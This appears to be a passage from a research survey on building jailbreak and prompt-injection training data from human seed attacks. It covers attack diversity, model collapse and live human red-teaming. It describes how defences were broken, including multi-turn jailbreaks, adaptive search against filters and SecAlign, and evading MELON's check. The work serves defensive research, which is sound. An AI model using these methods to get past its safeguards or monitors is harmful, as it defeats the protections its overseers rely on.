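Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the variety of successful attacks on GPT-5.2 in *OpenRT*, using mean pairwise distance. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, which mutate prompts that people wrote, scored 0.60 and 0.53. PAIR, in which a model revises its own attempts, scored 0.79. These scores could mean that starting from human prompts reduces variety, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such mutations often converge on similar patterns.

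Some of these scores rest on very few successful attacks, however. AutoDAN succeeded on 2.0% of requests, GPTFuzzer on 11.0% and PAIR on 38.5%. If the test used all 200 of HarmBench's standard requests, those rates correspond to 4, 22 and 77 successes, and AutoDAN's score is an average over six pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute Rainbow Teaming's near-zero score to virtually identical prompts, but its 0.5% success rate would be one prompt, with no other to compare it to.

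Larger samples still wouldn't show whether the tactics came from people, because the distance only compares the attacks with one another. A thousand unrelated attacks that a model invented without any human seed could score much higher than a thousand close copies of an inventive human jailbreak, which would score near zero.

The text of an attack may not reveal its origin. If one of PAIR's prompts uses role-play, the model may have generated that tactic independently or learned it from jailbreaks in its training data. In OpenRT, DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote the prompts for PAIR and made the mutations for the other two methods. To trace a tactic to a human seed, developers need to record which seed produced each example and compare the results with unseeded data.

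### Success as a guide for training data

Zymet and colleagues propose their selector as a way to build safety training sets, but they didn't train a model on its attacks, so it is unknown whether training on the aggressive selector's 4,500 successes against Llama-3-70B would protect a model better than training on the 876 from random choice. The other studies give dataset builders good reason to keep some failed attacks too.

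Suppose a rare tactic appears in 10% of the generated attacks and succeeds 10% of the time, while the others succeed 40% of the time. If the builder keeps only the successful attacks, the rare tactic's share falls to 2.7%. The tactic may have worked well for the person who invented it but fail now because the generator applies it clumsily. Filtering for success would then remove the tactics least familiar to the generator, which the human seeds were supposed to add.

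Attacks that fail can still be useful for training. An attack that fails on one model may work on another, or on a later version of the same model. WildJailbreak's training prompts had to pass checks on their topic and harmfulness but didn't have to succeed against a target model. Training on them still prevented most of the human jailbreaks in the DAN test.

Some failed attacks should be discarded because the generator garbled them or lost the request. Anthropic's researchers used a better filter for these on the test attacks for their classifiers, discarding any attack that failed even against a helpful-only model. This filter removes broken attacks without favouring subjects on which the target is weak, although it can also reject attacks that are too difficult for the helpful-only model to follow.

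A builder can then guarantee every tactic and category of request a minimum number of examples, and use success to decide how many more each tactic gets. The cautious selector is the better starting point for such a dataset because it found more successful attacks without making them more alike. The aggressive selector suits a developer who wants to find a particular model's weaknesses quickly and repair them. The developer would need to run it again after each repair, because its estimates describe the model before that repair.

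## Repeated rewriting of human text by language models

Safety researchers rarely measure how much a generator makes a human-written attack resemble its own usual output, but other researchers have measured this effect in ordinary text. They had models rewrite the same sentence many times, or had dozens of models answer the same question, and compared the results. The findings apply only partly to seeded pipelines, because none of these texts are jailbreaks and a pipeline usually rewrites each seed only once.

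### Attractor cycles

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. They gave 1,000 English sentences written by people to eight models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families, and ran smaller tests on paragraphs and on Chinese. The models settled into alternating between two versions, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier, instead of drifting further from the original wording with every round. The researchers call this an attractor cycle, after the mathematical term for a state that a system settles into.

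Their score for the cycle uses the edit distance $d$, which is 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for texts with almost nothing in common. If $T_i$ is the text after round $i$, the score over 15 rounds is

$$\tau = 1-\frac{d(T_3,T_1)+d(T_4,T_2)+\cdots+d(T_{15},T_{13})}{13}.$$

Text that alternates perfectly between two versions scores 1. In English, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. For comparison, a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, which corresponds to a score of 0.32. When GPT-4o-mini repeatedly polished, simplified or translated paragraphs, after about seven rounds each version differed little from the one two rounds earlier.

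The researchers tried to break the cycle by picking one of four prompts at random each round and by alternating among four models, but neither worked. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made the versions differ more, but the alternation persisted up to a temperature of 1.5, and higher settings produced nonsense. A long prompt demanding varied words and sentence structures lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Changing 5% of the text between rounds lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 when words were replaced with synonyms and to 0.62 when words were swapped. When the model could also see the previous version and had to avoid it, it cycled among three versions instead of two.

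In each round, the model wrote ten candidates and the researchers kept the most probable one. This selection probably strengthened the cycle. Keeping a random candidate instead weakened the cycle and preserved the meaning almost as well.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found much more variety with ordinary random sampling. GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct sentences in 50 rounds, and at least 66% of its chains were still producing new sentences between rounds 451 and 500. But a sentence counted as new even if it differed by only one character, and each chain kept returning to a core of about ten sentences. The two studies are compatible because sampling keeps producing new wording that is mostly close to wording the model has used before.

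### One rewrite or many

*Rapid Response* and WildJailbreak's developers rewrote each seed or request only once, so their data can't cycle. Rainbow Teaming is closer to the experiments on repeated rewriting because it rewrites its own rewrites, though it also changes the topic and style each time.

Most of the drift happens in the first round of rewriting, which every seeded pipeline includes, so stopping after one round doesn't avoid it. Wang and colleagues found that similarity to the original meaning dropped in the first round and then mostly held steady, with later rounds largely replacing words with synonyms. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for repeated revision of scientific writing, where the changes shrank roughly exponentially from round to round as the text approached the model's preferred style.

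Wang and colleagues give an example in which a person had written a rambling paragraph in praise of Australia, with run-on sentences and missing apostrophes. After one round of rewriting, the grammar was tidy and a slogan about an honest day's pay had become "fair compensation for hard work". The phrase "fair go", which the writer had put in quotation marks, survived every round. A jailbreak might similarly lose its odd phrasing but keep a tactic that the seed states openly. For example, the bookshop's librarians would still disagree but might stop interrupting each other.

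Repeated rewriting can also change the tone. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites experiments modelled on the game of telephone, in which the toxicity and positivity of a text moved towards stable values as models passed it along. If a generator settles on a mild tone, each rewrite would soften a harmful request a little more. Some variants in *Rapid Response* had already softened after one rewrite.

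Proliferation has one advantage over plain paraphrasing, because the new request in each variant keeps the subjects varied even if the framing becomes uniform.

### Similar answers from different models

Using several generators should help if each model has its own habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much models differ on 100 open-ended queries from WildChat, the chat logs that also supplied some of WildTeaming's seeds. Their main results cover 25 models, which each answered every query 50 times at temperature 1.0. They compared the answers by embedding similarity.

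A single model's answers to one query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little diversity if their training overlaps, so SESG's three generators may not have provided three independent sources of variety.

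*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the problem. The original study used answers to different queries as its baseline, and these scored only 0.1 to 0.2 in similarity because they shared no subject. The critics instead compared answers to the same query that expressed different ideas. Half of those pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. A similarity of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what one would expect if their answers expressed different ideas. Some convergence remained, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

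The original study also lacked a human comparison. Its best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90.2% of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may partly be copying a human habit.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for a single word and counts exact matches instead of using embeddings. Asked to name a tree, 105 models said "oak" 95% of the time, compared with 31% of people. Across 20 such categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The human figures come from American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

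Models that avoid the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, and 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan. A developer who asks several generators for an unusual jailbreak tactic may get the same one from most of them.

The choice of generators may matter more than their number. The models with the most distinctive answers were lightly trained after pretraining or tuned to play personas, while the major companies' assistants were the most alike. In open models with published intermediate stages, answers moved most towards the common ones during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the panel's favourite rose from 23% to 54% during this stage,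 although part of the rise came from learning to answer questions at all. A lightly trained model would probably also refuse less often, which would help here, but it might write worse attacks.

Instructions to be creative seem to change wording more than ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and one measure of how widely the answers spread in embedding space more than tripled. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. A developer who checked only the embeddings could mistake the wider spread for a large increase in the variety of tactics.

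None of these prompts included a human example, so their outputs show what generators write without a seed, like the unseeded data in the control experiment described earlier. A seed can move a generator away from its usual answer, and different seeds can move it in different directions. Adding human seeds is therefore likely to increase variety more than adding generators. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* makes a related point about crowdsourcing, where variety comes naturally from differences between participants.

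### Model collapse

Losses can also build up in the models themselves if each new generator trains on the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and had it write a dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued for nine generations. When they used no original text after the first round, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34, meaning the models got worse at predicting real text. In one example, the last model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. When the researchers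 mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time, the decline was minor.

Rare material can vanish even if the model has no preference for common material. Suppose one in 10,000 training examples contains a certain tactic, and the model learns that share exactly. If it writes 10,000 new examples, the chance that none of them contains the tactic is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10000}\right)^{10000}\approx 0.37.$$

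The next model then cannot learn it. If the process continues, the tactic has about a 73% chance of disappearing by the fifth batch. In the earlier toy model, rare tactics disappeared because the generator handled them badly, but here they disappear by chance alone.

The experiment probably overstates the speed of the decline, because the researchers generated text by searching for probable continuations, which already neglects rare ones. It also differs from most seeded pipelines, including WildTeaming, *Rapid Response* and SESG, because their generators don't train on the attacks they write. Model collapse would become a direct concern if a company trained its next attack generator on the last one's attacks, or if the chat logs it mined for seeds were full of jailbreaks written by models.

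### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. They trained a series of small language models, from 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. The models' errors grew when the stories each generation of models wrote replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

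The larger dataset wasn't the whole explanation. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the old data with an equally large amount of new synthetic data, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. A simplified mathematical model gives the same ordering. If one round of fitting produces an error of $c$, the error after $n$ rounds of replacement is about $nc$. If the data accumulate, it is at most

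$$c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c\approx 1.64c.$$

After ten rounds, replacement gives an error of about $10c$ and accumulation at most $1.55c$.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so this experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset, not of human writing in particular. Average error can also stay low while rare features disappear. In a test on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Unusual tactics in a set of jailbreaks are also rare features, so they could be lost in the same way.

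Later research has qualified the result. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that a mixture of real and synthetic data generally remains worse than real data alone unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse in well-behaved models, but that other models still collapse. By contrast, *Position* (2025) points out that error need not grow without limit when synthetic data accumulate, even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

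The papers disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps growing, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixed dataset with an equally large real one. Sangfor's staff have thirty examples of a new attack and can't choose 4,000 human ones instead, so the finding that the originals are worth keeping is more useful to them.

Keeping the original seeds in the training data may not be enough if they are a tiny part of it. Thirty seeds added to 4,000 synthetic examples make up less than 1% of the data. To reach the 10% that Shumailov and colleagues preserved, each seed would have to appear about 15 times. We don't know whether that would help a guardrail, because their 10% was a random sample of varied text, not repeated copies of a few prompts. Saving the seeds has a more certain benefit because each new batch can start from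 them, as in the toy model.

Developers would also need to measure more than average scores. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates which individual skills a model has on school mathematics problems before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. A safety team could do the same for attack tactics, testing the rare ones separately.

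### Human adversarial questions as seeds

An older experiment shows that amplification can make a model more robust against people despite these problems. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) studied models that answer questions about a passage of text. People had already written questions designed to fool such a model, but collecting them was expensive. Bartolo and colleagues trained a question generator on these human questions and used it to build a much larger set. Their pipeline selected passages, picked out possible answers, wrote a question for each, and filtered or relabelled the results.

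Crowdworkers who tried to fool the resulting model succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the synthetic questions. The new model also did better on nine of 12 other question-answering datasets. The crowdworker test is especially valuable because people wrote new questions while interacting with the model, so the model couldn't succeed just by recognising the generator's style.

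Like a seeded safety pipeline, the design uses a small set of human attacks, a single stage of generation, and a filter at the end. But question writing was easier to amplify than jailbreak writing. Each question was based on a passage that supplied new material and contained the answer, so the researchers could check the labels against it. The generator also had no reason to refuse to write the questions or to soften them. A jailbreak generator has to invent more of the text itself, and its safety training may lead it to refuse or soften the attacks.

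The comparison also measures the overall value of the synthetic questions and does not isolate the contribution of the human questions used to produce them. A generator trained on ordinary questions might have provided some of the same benefit.

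## Human attackers against trained defences

Most of the tests described so far replay recorded attacks, but people attacking live can change their approach after every refusal. In 2024 and 2025 they got past defences that had stopped most or all of the automated attacks tried on them. By 2026, models trained to attack were outdoing people in some tests.

### Conversations against single messages

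*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red-teamers with six automated attacks on four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The RR and Cygnet defences alter the model's internal activity to disrupt harmful answers. LAT trains the model while disturbing that activity, and DeRTa trains it to break off a harmful answer partway through. Up to three red-teamers tried each request, with 30 minutes each. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) on 240 HarmBench requests. The third column counts a request as a success if any of the six automated attacks succeeded.

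| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Cygnet did better than RR in automated tests, but human attackers broke Cygnet more often than RR. Cygnet's automated figures come from its developers' own tests, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

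The human attackers could also hold a conversation, while every automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. The other 8% succeeded on about 6% of the requests, close to the best automated attack's result against RR and LAT. People limited to one message would have written it differently, so 6% is a low estimate of what they could have done. Still, much of their advantage may have come from the extra turns.

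The automated attacks were also weak by later standards. RR is a form of the circuit-breaker defence. In 2025, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke circuit breakers on 100% of the HarmBench requests it tried.

Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. These could supply the multi-turn seeds that WildTeaming's single-message logs lack, but extracting tactics from them would be difficult. Red-teamers labelled each success with one main tactic from a list of seven. Against RR, the most common label was "direct request", given to 40 of 124 successes. A pipeline that looked for a reusable way to wrap a request might find little in those conversations, because they succeeded partly through the person's persistence.

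The collection is now dated as a test. *MultiBreak* (2026) describes a set of multi-turn attacks that open models wrote, and reports higher success rates than the human set on most of the newer models it tested. On GPT-4.1-mini the gap was more than 30%. But the human attackers were responding to particular 2024 models, and a replay sends the same messages whatever the new model answers, so the comparison doesn't show that models are better than people at adversarial conversation.

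### Twelve defences and 500 attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, reports attacks on 12 defences. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, four are filters, and two depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Automated attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

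The researchers also tested eight of the 12 defences in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants used prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. An automated search attacked 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded in each.

The researchers give several reasons why the comparison is uneven. The 100% figure pools the attempts of everyone who tried a scenario, often a large crowd, whereas the search had one run of up to 800 queries with no restarts. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and an attempt takes a person far more time than it takes a program.

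The contest's success rates per submission are even harder to interpret, because they probably reflect how people edited their prompts as well as the strength of the defence. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, so people who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. One filter appeared to help the attackers, since 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the filter and 9.3% without it.

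The automated search used encodings, other languages and disguises, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. Although new tactics are valuable as seeds, familiar ones adapted to each defence were enough to break most of the defences.

### Scripts and trained attackers

On Crucible, automated attacks eventually succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones, but automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, and only about 2% worked.

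In many of the challenges, the attacker has to extract a hidden string, so a script can check whether it has succeeded and try again if it hasn't. One script succeeded on its 614th attempt, whereas a person solved a different challenge on the 12th by presenting the request as a game. Automation's advantage here comes mostly from repeated attempts, so it is weak evidence about whether programs can invent the kind of attack that developers want as a seed.

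Purely automated approaches solved 76.9% of challenges, and those that mixed automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%. People may have turned to manual work when their scripts failed, so it didn't necessarily lower the success rate. Mulla and colleagues also acknowledge that users had more reason to write scripts for hard challenges than for ones they could solve in minutes.

Stronger evidence for automation comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. They tested it on scenarios from the prompt-injection contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which were not used in its training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 without this attack training roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack, and GPT-Red did far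 better than the humans.

GPT-Red also discovered a tactic that was new to its developers, in which the attack imitates the target model's reasoning. Another research group found it at about the same time. Automated attackers can therefore supply new tactics as well as variations on old ones, which weakens the case for relying on people for seeds. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't generate. GPT-Red's training included relatively few multi-turn attacks and requests for harmful content, which are the main subject of the seeded datasets.

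After training on GPT-Red's attacks, the defending model, GPT-5.6, resisted every human attack in a replay of the contest data, except one that the grader had wrongly scored as a success. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios and could adapt, some attacks still worked, though fewer than 4%. A model can therefore score perfectly on a replay and still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker.

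In the original contest, people broke all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded copy counted as another success. Some participants may have been writing variants of successful attacks by hand, as proliferation does with a generator.

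*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes an earlier contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, or about one in 30, a rate similar to the later contest's. NIST, the US standards agency, supports such competitions because real adversaries tailor their techniques to each target.

### People against machine-written training data

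None of these contests compares a model before and after training on synthetic attacks. OpenAI ran such a test, on rules that are simple to check. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to keep following a trusted instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, despite less trusted messages meant to override it. During training, a separate model without safety guardrails wrote attacks, tried each one on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it after seeing the result. It was instructed to explore several strategies, but the published method doesn't start from a collection of human attacks.

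The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models, with a bonus for success. A person attacking one type of task succeeded 36.2% of the time against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts (an average of 52, up from 33). When a second copy of the trained model checked the answers, the rate fell to 7.1%.

This is good evidence that training on machine-written attacks can protect a model against people who adapt. But the people attacked the same types of task that the model had trained on, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar tasks. The study also had no model trained on attacks from human seeds to compare with this unseeded one, as the control experiment described earlier would require.

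The protection looks weaker against a crowd. About 14 people attacked each of the 19 types of task on the trained model. If each had an independent 11.7% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded on a given type would be

$$1-(1-0.117)^{14}\approx 82\%.$$

The true figure is probably lower, because the successes cluster on the easier types of task. For the original model, the same calculation gives more than 99%. The crowd's success rate matters more than the individual's if the first person to succeed publishes the attack.

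### Missing examples or missing information

A human attack can succeed for reasons other than inadequate training data. Of the eight defences in the October 2025 contest, three involved no training on attacks, four were filters, and only one, Meta SecAlign, was a language model trained to resist attacks.

Meta SecAlign's weakness seems to come from its training data. The model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the two can be compared fairly closely. A standard attack template succeeded in 35% of cases against ordinary Llama and 5% against Meta SecAlign, but adaptive search succeeded in 100% and 96% respectively. The training did slow the search, raising the median number of queries before a success from 14 to 37. *The Attacker Moves Second* attributes the weakness to training on fixed attacks, and argues from experience with image classifiers that developers need to optimise attacks against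 the model during training.

Results from GPT-5.6 support that diagnosis. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in other ways, but the size of the change suggests that the older one mainly lacked suitable training examples. Li and colleagues suspect that a similar gap explains their results, since developers often train models to refuse in short, single-turn exchanges. Adding longer conversations to the training data could fill that gap without a new design.

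The filters lacked information, as Anthropic's output classifier did when it couldn't see the prompt. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot also reads the shop's email, and a message asks it to cancel an order. It should do so if the bookseller has told it to process cancellations, but not if the bookseller only wanted a summary of the inbox. A filter that sees only the email can't distinguish these cases. Like this email, many of the successful injections contained no obviously harmful text.

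Making such a filter stricter mostly adds false alarms. With one of these filters in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%, and the adaptive search still succeeded in 90% of cases.

Another defence, MELON, had a flaw in its procedure and no training set to improve. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew and could make the injection behave differently in the second run.

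Developers could tell these cases apart by retraining a defence on some red-teamers' successful attacks and testing it on attacks of the same type by other red-teamers. If the retrained defence blocks most of them with few extra false alarms, the original lacked examples. If false alarms rise about as fast as detections, the defence probably needs more information or a different design.

### Where the seeds come from

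People also find different attacks against different targets. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 28 jailbreaks, with 15 from Anthropic's bug bounty, five from red-teaming organisations and eight from published work. Nineteen rely on ciphers, and the rest use techniques such as role-play and injected instructions. Software can build all 28 from templates, without a language model.

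The tactics that WildTeaming found in chat logs use personas, fictional settings and other ways of framing a request much more often than the bounty hunters' tactics do. Bounty hunters had to get their text past a classifier, where disguise helps, while ordinary users only had to get a chatbot to comply. WildTeaming's screening probably widened the difference, since it discarded any jailbreak that a small model couldn't follow.

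Software can copy a cipher exactly, but adapting a conversational jailbreak to a new request usually requires a generator. Starting from bounty submissions therefore produces accurate copies of a narrow range of attacks, while starting from chat logs produces a wider range of framings but preserves less of the original detail.

Whether the source of the seeds matters more than their amplification depends on which attacks the defence has to stop. Amplification matters a great deal for attacks similar to a seed, as *Rapid Response* showed by comparing it with simply repeating the seeds. The range of seeds seems to matter more for unfamiliar families of attack, since Qi and colleagues' guardrail gained far more from a longer list of strategies than from longer training on a short one. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that aiming attacks at the current model's weaknesses may matter as much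 as either, since their method reduced human attackers' success by two-thirds without a collection of human seeds.

These studies used different models, attacks and judges, so they can't settle the question. A direct comparison would take equal numbers of seeds from chat logs and a bug bounty, and amplify each set once with a generator and once with software that only swaps the request. People would then carry out live attacks on four models, each trained on one of the resulting datasets. They would need to be free to use any type of attack, because a contest that rewarded ciphers would favour the models trained on bounty submissions.
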